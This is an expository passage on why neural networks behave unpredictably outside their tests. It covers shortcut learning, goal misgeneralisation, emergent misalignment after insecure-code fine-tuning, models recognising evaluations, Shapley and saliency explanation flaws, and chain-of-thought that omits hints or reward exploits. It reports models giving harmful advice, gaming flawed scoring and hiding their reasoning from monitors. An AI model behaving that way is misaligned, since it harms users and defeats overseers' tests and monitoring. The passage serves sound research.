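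In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to come after an opening bracket that it closes. Each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

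The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings such as `))((`, which are valid only under the counting rule. One group of networks accepted nearly all of them, and another group mostly rejected them. A few single-layer networks went by the first bracket. They cannot have done this on ordinary strings, because that rule gets only about 75% of those right. So these networks had a rule that affected their answers only on unfamiliar strings, and no test on ordinary strings would have revealed it. The researchers could often predict which rule a network would follow from white-box evidence about its internal computation.

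### Identical training runs, different networks

The best-known evidence from full-sized networks is in D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary tests. These networks may behave differently on other inputs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes random choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

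On average, a pair of the copies also disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera type, but a statistical test indicated that the small sample did not explain the difference.

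The spread was even larger in language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested them on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

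This problem also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so only that difference can be estimated from case numbers. A disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 grows by 0.2 a day, and so does a disease with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. But in the model, about 30% of the population has the ten-day disease at its peak, compared with about 4.5% for the two-day disease. Epidemiologists can tell the two apart by measuring *D* in patients, but engineers have no independent way to measure what a network's weights should be.

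A developer could instead train many copies of a network from different random seeds and keep the one that does best on a difficult test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies a version of this in which the test is whether small changes to an image can be proved not to change the network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one set of images also did well on a second set, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so a copy that looked robust may have done well by chance. The developer needs a second test set to find out which case applies.

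### Shortcuts in medical images

The stripes in the first example are a shortcut, meaning a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but isn't what the task is about. The network that uses the shortcut there scores only as well as the good one, but D'Amour and colleagues point out that a shortcut can also raise the ordinary test score. In a 2019 study they discuss, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink recorded a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information that the picture doesn't contain. The best possible network on that test would therefore use the ink, which won't be there if the network makes the first diagnosis. Every copy then tends to have the same fault, so comparing copies will not expose it.

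Hospital X-rays can contain shortcuts of this kind. The 2018 paper *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that networks could identify, with 100% accuracy, whether a portable chest X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department of the same hospital. Pneumonia rates differed between the two departments, so a network could improve its score by recognising the department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

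The usual safeguard is to test the network on data from other hospitals. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study from the first year of the pandemic, shows how this can fail. Developers had taken their COVID-positive images from some collections and their negative images from others, so a network could use almost any difference between the collections to tell positive from negative images. Most of the networks' performance came from these shortcuts. The researchers warned that outside data can contain the same shortcuts, in which case the network also passes the external test. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, later showed that even contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts in the same kind of data.

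Recent work suggests that inspecting images by hand will not reveal every shortcut. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), known shortcuts include visible features such as chest drains and surgical skin markings, but networks also exploit cues that are not obvious to people. One way to find hidden shortcuts is to change a single thing in an image and see how the output responds. *RoentMod* (2025) does this with a tool that edits real chest X-rays, and its results indicate that current diagnostic models may use shortcuts. The paper suggests that a model trained to recognise several diseases at once may treat one disease as a sign of another. Such edits are a better test than more X-rays from the same hospital because they separate features that usually occur together, but they test only the features that somebody thinks of editing.

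### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

A network trained by reinforcement learning takes actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained this way on a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

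Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They argue that this may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm. For example, a delivery robot with the wrong goal will drive competently to the wrong place, while a confused one might stop in the road.

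It is hard to predict which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape generally mattered more than colour to agents trained to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, so an engineer relying on the earlier result would have predicted the later one wrongly.

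Behaviour outside the training conditions can be partly predictable, at least in small mazes with a few colours and shapes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents on one goal or on two goals in turn, and tested them in 276 kinds of maze that each contained a pair of objects. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted which object of an unseen pair the agent would choose more often, with about 90% accuracy. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences significantly. The researchers also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy.

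Langosco and colleagues found that separating the features during training, by placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels, greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes also changing the training objective. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so an agent loses little by failing in a few rare levels. Minimax regret minimises the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward in any level, so a failure in a rare level counts as much as one in a common level. The paper proves that, in its formal setting, this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation and maximising average reward does not. In grid-world games, training methods based on regret did better than the standard one but did not always find the ideal solution. These remedies all need training levels in which the coin and the end of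 the level are apart, so someone must first notice that the two usually go together.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Developers adapt a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of similar tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband hire a contract killer. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning.

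The researchers first reported this effect in 2025 and call it emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They hypothesise that the model picks up the intent that the examples suggest. This resembles the zebra crossings, because "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit all 6,000 examples and differ only on other questions.

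A developer who finds such a problem might try to dilute the bad examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and under 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as a Python string, as in a programming task, the rates rose to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1.

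In another experiment, researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so a tester who used only those questions would have passed it. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour of models trained on insecure code.

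Researchers still dispute how common and how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in a model with 14 billion weights, using risky financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model and even to protect it against more bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparent correction largely disappeared when the researchers made the lengths equal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate also changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. A figure such as 20% therefore depends on the questions and the scoring as well as on the model.

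There is better evidence that the effect has a definite cause inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would score on particular questions afterwards. Engineers may one day be able to forecast such side effects, but for now they have to restart the test count after even a narrow update.

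### When the model recognises the test

Tests of language models usually consist of written prompts that differ from real conversations in many small ways. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to say which were which. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

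These figures are uncertain because all the models judged real conversations with Anthropic's Claude to be more natural than those with other assistants, so a score depends partly on which assistant wrote the real transcripts. The researchers corrected for this, but the figures measure what models can do when asked, not what they do unprompted. For unprompted recognition, the researchers cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using each model's internal activity.

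It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. In some experiments, strengthening or weakening a model's internal signal for "this is a test" changed how safely it behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In others, adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, had little effect on its answers.

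Test recognition matters to a safety case even if it changes a model's behaviour only sometimes. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *q* of real demands, recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and never fails on a test that it recognises. Its measured failure rate will be (1 − *r*) × *q*. If *r* is 0.8, the measured rate is a fifth of the true one, and a claim of one failure in 10,000 needs 150,000 clean tests instead of the usual 30,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean tests can support the claim. Nobody can estimate *r* reliably, because a model can recognise a test without showing it in its output. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

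### Dividing the operating domain into cells

Engineers can try to prevent surprises by listing the conditions in the operating domain and making sure they have data for each combination. EASA names the completeness and representativeness of data sets among the main challenges of machine learning in aviation. For a self-parking car, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides the brightness of the car's lights into two ranges, ambient light and fog into five each, and rain, snow and speed into three each, which gives 1,350 combinations.

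That is manageable, but the number grows quickly. They also list two types of car park, two types of road user and three kinds of bad road surface, which would bring the total to 16,200 cells. At 3,000 failure-free tests per cell, enough for a claim of one failure in 1,000, testing them all would take about 49 million tests. With 20 parameters of ten values each, there are 10²⁰ cells. A fleet of cameras taking a billion pictures a second, each in a new cell, would need more than 3,000 years to cover them all.

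Engineers can instead run a weaker test that covers every pair of values. Twenty parameters with ten values each have 19,000 such pairs. One picture covers 190 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen pictures can cover them all. This test finds failures that depend on two conditions, such as fog at high speed, but it can miss failures that need three, such as dark clothing, a wet road and a low sun.

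Even a complete grid covers only the parameters on the list. The hospital researchers would not have listed "inverted colours" as a parameter, since they did not know about it. One picture in a cell is also weak evidence about the other pictures in the same cell, which can differ in every pixel. Counting examples per cell is still useful because it shows where there are no data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use the same ranges while the car is driving to estimate how far to trust the detector under the current conditions.

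### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Where the training data have gaps, a separate detector could recognise unfamiliar inputs and stop the car or hand control to a person. Such detectors usually compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Their error rates were high in the older published tests. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Weitang Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. A common method based on the classifier's own confidence then mistook about 51% of unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Their own score reduced this to about 33%. Training the network on a large collection of other unfamiliar images reduced it to about 3%, but that helps only if the unfamiliar inputs met in use resemble that collection.

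Suppose again that a network fails on the one image in 1,000 that comes from unsampled conditions. A detector that misses a third of these images leaves a failure rate of about one in 3,000. To reduce the rate to one in 10,000, it would have to miss no more than one in ten. Engineers would have to demonstrate this on conditions that they have by definition not sampled. If the detector also rejects 5% of familiar images, a camera running at 30 frames a second produces one or two false alarms every second, so the system has to combine many frames before it acts.

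Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has theoretical limits. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Zhen Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in several general settings, no algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn a nearly optimal detector for whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a new camera sometimes takes pictures just like the old one's, nothing in such a picture shows which camera took it. The paper also identifies more restricted conditions under which learning is possible, so detectors can still be useful. But any claim about a detector needs assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, and the safety case has to defend those assumptions.

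A detector that relies on the network's own output can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In the two-weight example, the network that learned stripes outputs 0.0 for a person on an unpainted road, the same as for an empty road. Because empty roads are familiar, the detector would not flag the input.

### Larger models and predictable shifts

Engineers can still say something useful about how networks will behave in new conditions. The strongest evidence is that larger models often perform better in them. D'Amour and colleagues compared the 50 copies of ResNet-50 with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million other images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

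| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger network is twice as accurate on ObjectNet and nearly three times as accurate on pixelated images. Its copies also give conflicting predictions on half as many ObjectNet images.

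Accuracy under some changes in conditions is also predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that accuracy under several kinds of shift rose closely with accuracy on ordinary data. Where this holds, a developer can estimate a new network's accuracy under a known shift from its ordinary test score alone. The relationship was much weaker for some shifts, such as those in a data set of tissue samples from different hospitals, but it still gives engineers a good reason to prefer the more accurate of two networks.

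A safety case, however, covers one particular network with frozen weights. The trend appears when researchers compare networks whose ordinary scores are far apart, and it is of little use for comparing networks whose scores are nearly the same. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on any of the corrupted images. The larger network has this problem too, and its copies vary more than those of ResNet-50 on low-contrast images. An engineer may know that networks of this type tend to perform well on images from a new camera and still not know whether a particular copy will.

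The trend also covers only shifts that somebody has measured with labelled images from both the original and the changed conditions. If a new kind of street lighting appears next year, there will be no data to fit the line to. Even a very good line, one that predicts average accuracy to within half a percentage point, would not be precise enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in 200.

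Some kinds of behaviour get worse as models become more capable. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was almost absent in weaker models but appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from the more recent GPT-4.1. Newer models were also better than older ones at recognising tests in every company's model family that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues examined, so test results are hardest to apply to real use for the models that do best on tests.

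## Explanations of individual outputs

The detector that responds to zebra stripes passes every test its developers can draw from their own photographs. If an engineer could see why it gave a warning on just one of those photographs, they would find the fault before anyone stepped onto a road without stripes. Safety engineers hope that explanations of individual outputs will reveal such faults.

An explanation used in a safety case has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network really computed. An explanation that points to the pedestrian when the network responded to the stripes of the crossing is worse than none, because it falsely reassures the engineer. The explanation also has to be complete enough to expose a wrong reason. A coloured patch over the whole crossing, covering both the person and the stripes, may be accurate and still not show which of them mattered. Finally,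 the explanation has to be usable. A printout of every multiplication the network performed on the image would be faithful and complete, but nobody could tell from it that the network had relied on the stripes.

### Arguing that a network is interpretable enough

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, turned requirements like these into an argument pattern, a reusable part of a safety case with blanks for the developer to fill in. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The developer has to specify the model, the kind of interpretability it needs and the context. To support the claim, the developer must then show that the method gives the required kind of explanation and is faithful enough to the model. The explanation must also reach the right audience at the right time and in the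 right setting, in a format that audience understands. For example, a diagnostic system may have to supply an explanation with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need one only after an incident.

Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a retinal scan into a map of the tissues in the eye, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in much the same order, so they can follow the system's logic. They see the map beside each diagnosis, in a form they already use. Ward and Habli consider this method faithful by definition because the map is a step in the system's computation.

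That is true of the map, because a clinician can compare it with the scan and catch a badly drawn one. But Ward and Habli note that the example leaves both networks uninterpreted. If the map is good and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician can't tell what went wrong between them. The diagnosing network may also reach correct diagnoses by relying on some quirk of the maps, and nothing on the screen will show this.

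How interpretable a system must be depends on why people need to understand it. Ward and Habli distinguish retrospective understanding, used to find out what went wrong in an accident and why, from prospective understanding, used to predict and prevent harmful decisions. Ward's guidance for safety engineers, *Interpretability requirements*, adds that one project may have to explain accidents for legal reasons, while predicting the system's behaviour may matter more for a project that cannot tolerate any accident. An accident investigator has one input and one output to account for, so a faithful explanation of that output may be enough, but someone predicting the system's behaviour has to consider inputs that nobody has seen yet.

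### Scoring the parts of an input

Most methods for explaining one output give a score to each feature of the input, such as a pixel or an entry in a patient's record. Suppose a network recommends how far a car should stay behind the vehicle in front. It has learned to leave two seconds on a dry road and four on a soaked one, so it computes

```
gap in metres = 2 × speed × (1 + wetness)
```

with speed in metres per second and wetness between 0 and 1. At 20 metres per second on a soaked road, it recommends 80 metres.

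The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. Here the gap grows by 4 metres for each extra metre per second of speed, and by 0.4 metres for each extra hundredth of wetness. For an image classifier, software can colour each pixel by its gradient to produce a heat map called a saliency map. Gradients are quick to compute, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes. If a network is already certain of its answer, the pixels that made it certain can have gradients near zero, because changing them slightly barely affects the output.

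A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the network around one input. LIME, a widely used method, makes many random variations of the input, runs the network on each and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting nearby variations more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. A surrogate for the soaked road would give about 4 metres of gap for each extra metre per second, which is twice the correct figure for a dry road, so the developer has to decide how far from the input the surrogate needs to be accurate.

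Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. For a network, the features are the players, and what they share out is the difference between the output and the output for a baseline input. Let *n* be the number of features and *v*(*S*) the output when the features in the group *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The credit for feature *i* is

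```
credit(i) = sum over all S without i of
    |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )
```

where |*S*| is the number of features in the group. This amounts to switching the features from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that feature *i* makes. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of one half.

One defensible baseline for the gap network is all zeros, a stationary car on a dry road. Raising speed from zero to its actual value increases the recommended gap from 0 to 40 metres on a dry road and from 0 to 80 on a wet one, so speed gets the average, 60 metres of credit. Wetness adds nothing to the gap for a stationary car and 40 metres at the car's actual speed, so it gets 20. An equally defensible baseline is ordinary driving, say 15 metres per second on a dry road, for which the network recommends 30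 metres. The same steps give speed 15 metres of credit and wetness 35.

| | Baseline: stationary, dry | Baseline: 15 m/s, dry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the baseline | 0 m | 30 m |
| Credit for speed | 60 m | 15 m |
| Credit for wetness | 20 m | 35 m |
| Gap to explain | 80 m | 50 m |

Speed gets three times as much credit as wetness with one baseline, but less than half as much with the other. Both sets of credits are correct, since one explains why the network recommended 80 metres rather than 0 and the other explains why it recommended 80 rather than 30. An investigator who asks only why the network recommended 80 metres has not specified which comparison they mean. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds that credits depend on the baseline even in linear models, and says that choosing an appropriate baseline is difficult.

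*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that another version of the Shapley value method can credit a feature the model never uses. This version averages the output over training examples that share the known feature values, instead of filling in a baseline. In one example, the output is *y*² and does not depend on a second feature, *x*. The input has *x* = 5 and *y* = 5, a combination so rare that the average output over the data is about 2.5. Every training example with *x* = 5 also has *y* = 5, so knowing *x* determines *y*, and each feature gets half of the difference between 25 and 2.5. In a diabetes model with ten features, this version credited all seven that had no effect on the output. An auditor relying on it could therefore wrongly conclude that a model uses a patient's sex.

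Computing exact Shapley values means running the network on every combination of features, about 34 million for 25 features, so software estimates them from a sample of combinations. For images, it usually blocks out groups of pixels. The estimates therefore have sampling error in addition to the uncertainty about the baseline.

### Checking explanations against the network

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random values, starting at the output layer and working back. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights the regions that matter most to the last image-processing layers. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, which produce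 sharper pictures, gave almost the same maps however many layers they randomised.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training data. These networks had not learned what the pictures show, yet the saliency method Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps that failed this test looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a neural network.

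Looking at the maps is a poor way to judge them. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the originals. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the map still contains parts of the original image.

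A method that fails these checks cannot support a claim about what a network has learned. Passing them is weaker evidence, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the results of the randomised-weights check depend on the data, so the check is not enough on its own for comparing methods.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether users can learn what they want to know about a network from the scores, such as whether it responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Their theorems cover methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output, and which treat features separately when the network does. For networks of moderate complexity, no rule based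 on such scores can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule has at least a 90% chance of detecting watermark use in every network that uses the watermark, there must be some network that ignores it for which the rule has at least a 90% chance of wrongly reporting use.

With a single feature, the score must equal the output minus the average baseline output, for example 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Two networks that share those two numbers both get 0.2, even if one's output rises as the feature increases from its current value and the other's falls. The score depends on what the network does at the baseline, far from the current value, but the user is asking what it does near the current value.

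These are worst-case results, so the methods might still work on networks produced by ordinary training. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and used the methods' scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. Scores from SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, and from integrated gradients were close to guesswork in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tables of data but not on images. The image test was hard because it used single pixels, while people usually read heat maps by region. Even in a family of very simple one-feature formulas, the sign of the score was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

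Their alternative is to change the feature and run the network again. If engineers know how fast the output can change, they can calculate how many runs they need. Under their assumptions, five runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, with at least a 90% chance of detecting such a move and no false alarms. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 runs. The method is reliable, but it is a black-box test around one input, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

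Retraining can change which features a faithful explanation ranks highest. In the network with one weight for the person and one for the stripes, two equally accurate copies relied on different features. A faithful ranking puts the person first for one copy and the stripes first for the other. Using the same ranking for both copies would be wrong about one of them, and the only other choice is not to rank the two features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this conflict arises in general for features that vary together. Rankings that differ between copies are acceptable in a safety case, because it covers one frozen network, but the explanations have to be produced again after every retraining.

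### Whether explanations help people catch errors

When a safety case relies on a person to reject wrong outputs, the assessor needs evidence that explanations help people do so. Reviews of the experiments are not encouraging on average. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments with 7,706 participants and found only a small gain from adding explanations to an AI's prediction. The reported gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias.

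The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is more favourable, reporting better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. Some of that improvement may come from the predictions rather than the explanations when doctors receive both together. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, which separates the two effects, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

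Explanations can also improve accuracy without helping people catch more of the AI's errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because most of the advice was correct, following it more often raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points.

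The researchers also showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the car's specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined advice. By design, the AI was right equally often whether or not the conclusions agreed, so agreement did not indicate that the advice was right. Both conclusions came from the same underlying model, so they could share its mistakes.

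In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone. The paper concludes that the reasoning helps physicians identify errors, but its figures give little support for that. When both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% without it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that allowed for this, but the advantage was no longer significant in the cases where all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong.

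Explanations more easily mislead readers without expertise. DHInsights reports that in a 2026 study of skin disease, explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1% when it was wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people with no experience of AI who read a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience switched 36.9% of the time when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

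Explanations that point to something the reader can check may do less harm. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who saw explanations that picked out the relevant passages relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. This doesn't show that such explanations help, and the paper warns that selective quotation could be very persuasive.

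*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure with help from a deliberately biased AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw only its predictions. It fell by 9.1 points when they also saw explanations, which were meant to expose this kind of fault. The explanations may have helped a little, but the difference was not significant.

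### Networks that explain themselves in words

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the text looks like an explanation that anyone can read. Researchers check it by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the bias. In one version, the correct answer to every example question was A, and the models then tended to choose A for new questions. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Such changes reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The rest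 gave reasons connected with the question.

Later models write much longer reasoning, and developers train them to use it to solve problems. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark about what a professor thinks or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

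The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring gave points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings the flaw came up in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Other measurements from 2025 were more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions that arise without planted hints, such as arguing plausibly both that X is bigger than Y and that Y is bigger than X. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated experiments like Anthropic's with tasks too hard for the models to do without writing out the steps, and found that the reasoning then exposed what the models were doing. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that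 most leading models could be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly, through their reasoning, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier.

These results are consistent if the text is sometimes part of the computation and sometimes only accompanies it. A model that has to carry intermediate results from one step to the next will write them down. A hint that gives away the answer requires no intermediate steps, so it can affect the output through the network's internal activity while the text imitates arguments in the training data, where people justify answers by referring to the question. Training that rewards only the final answer does not correct this mismatch.

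In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path inside the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned to describe addition differently from how it had learned to do it, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the description.

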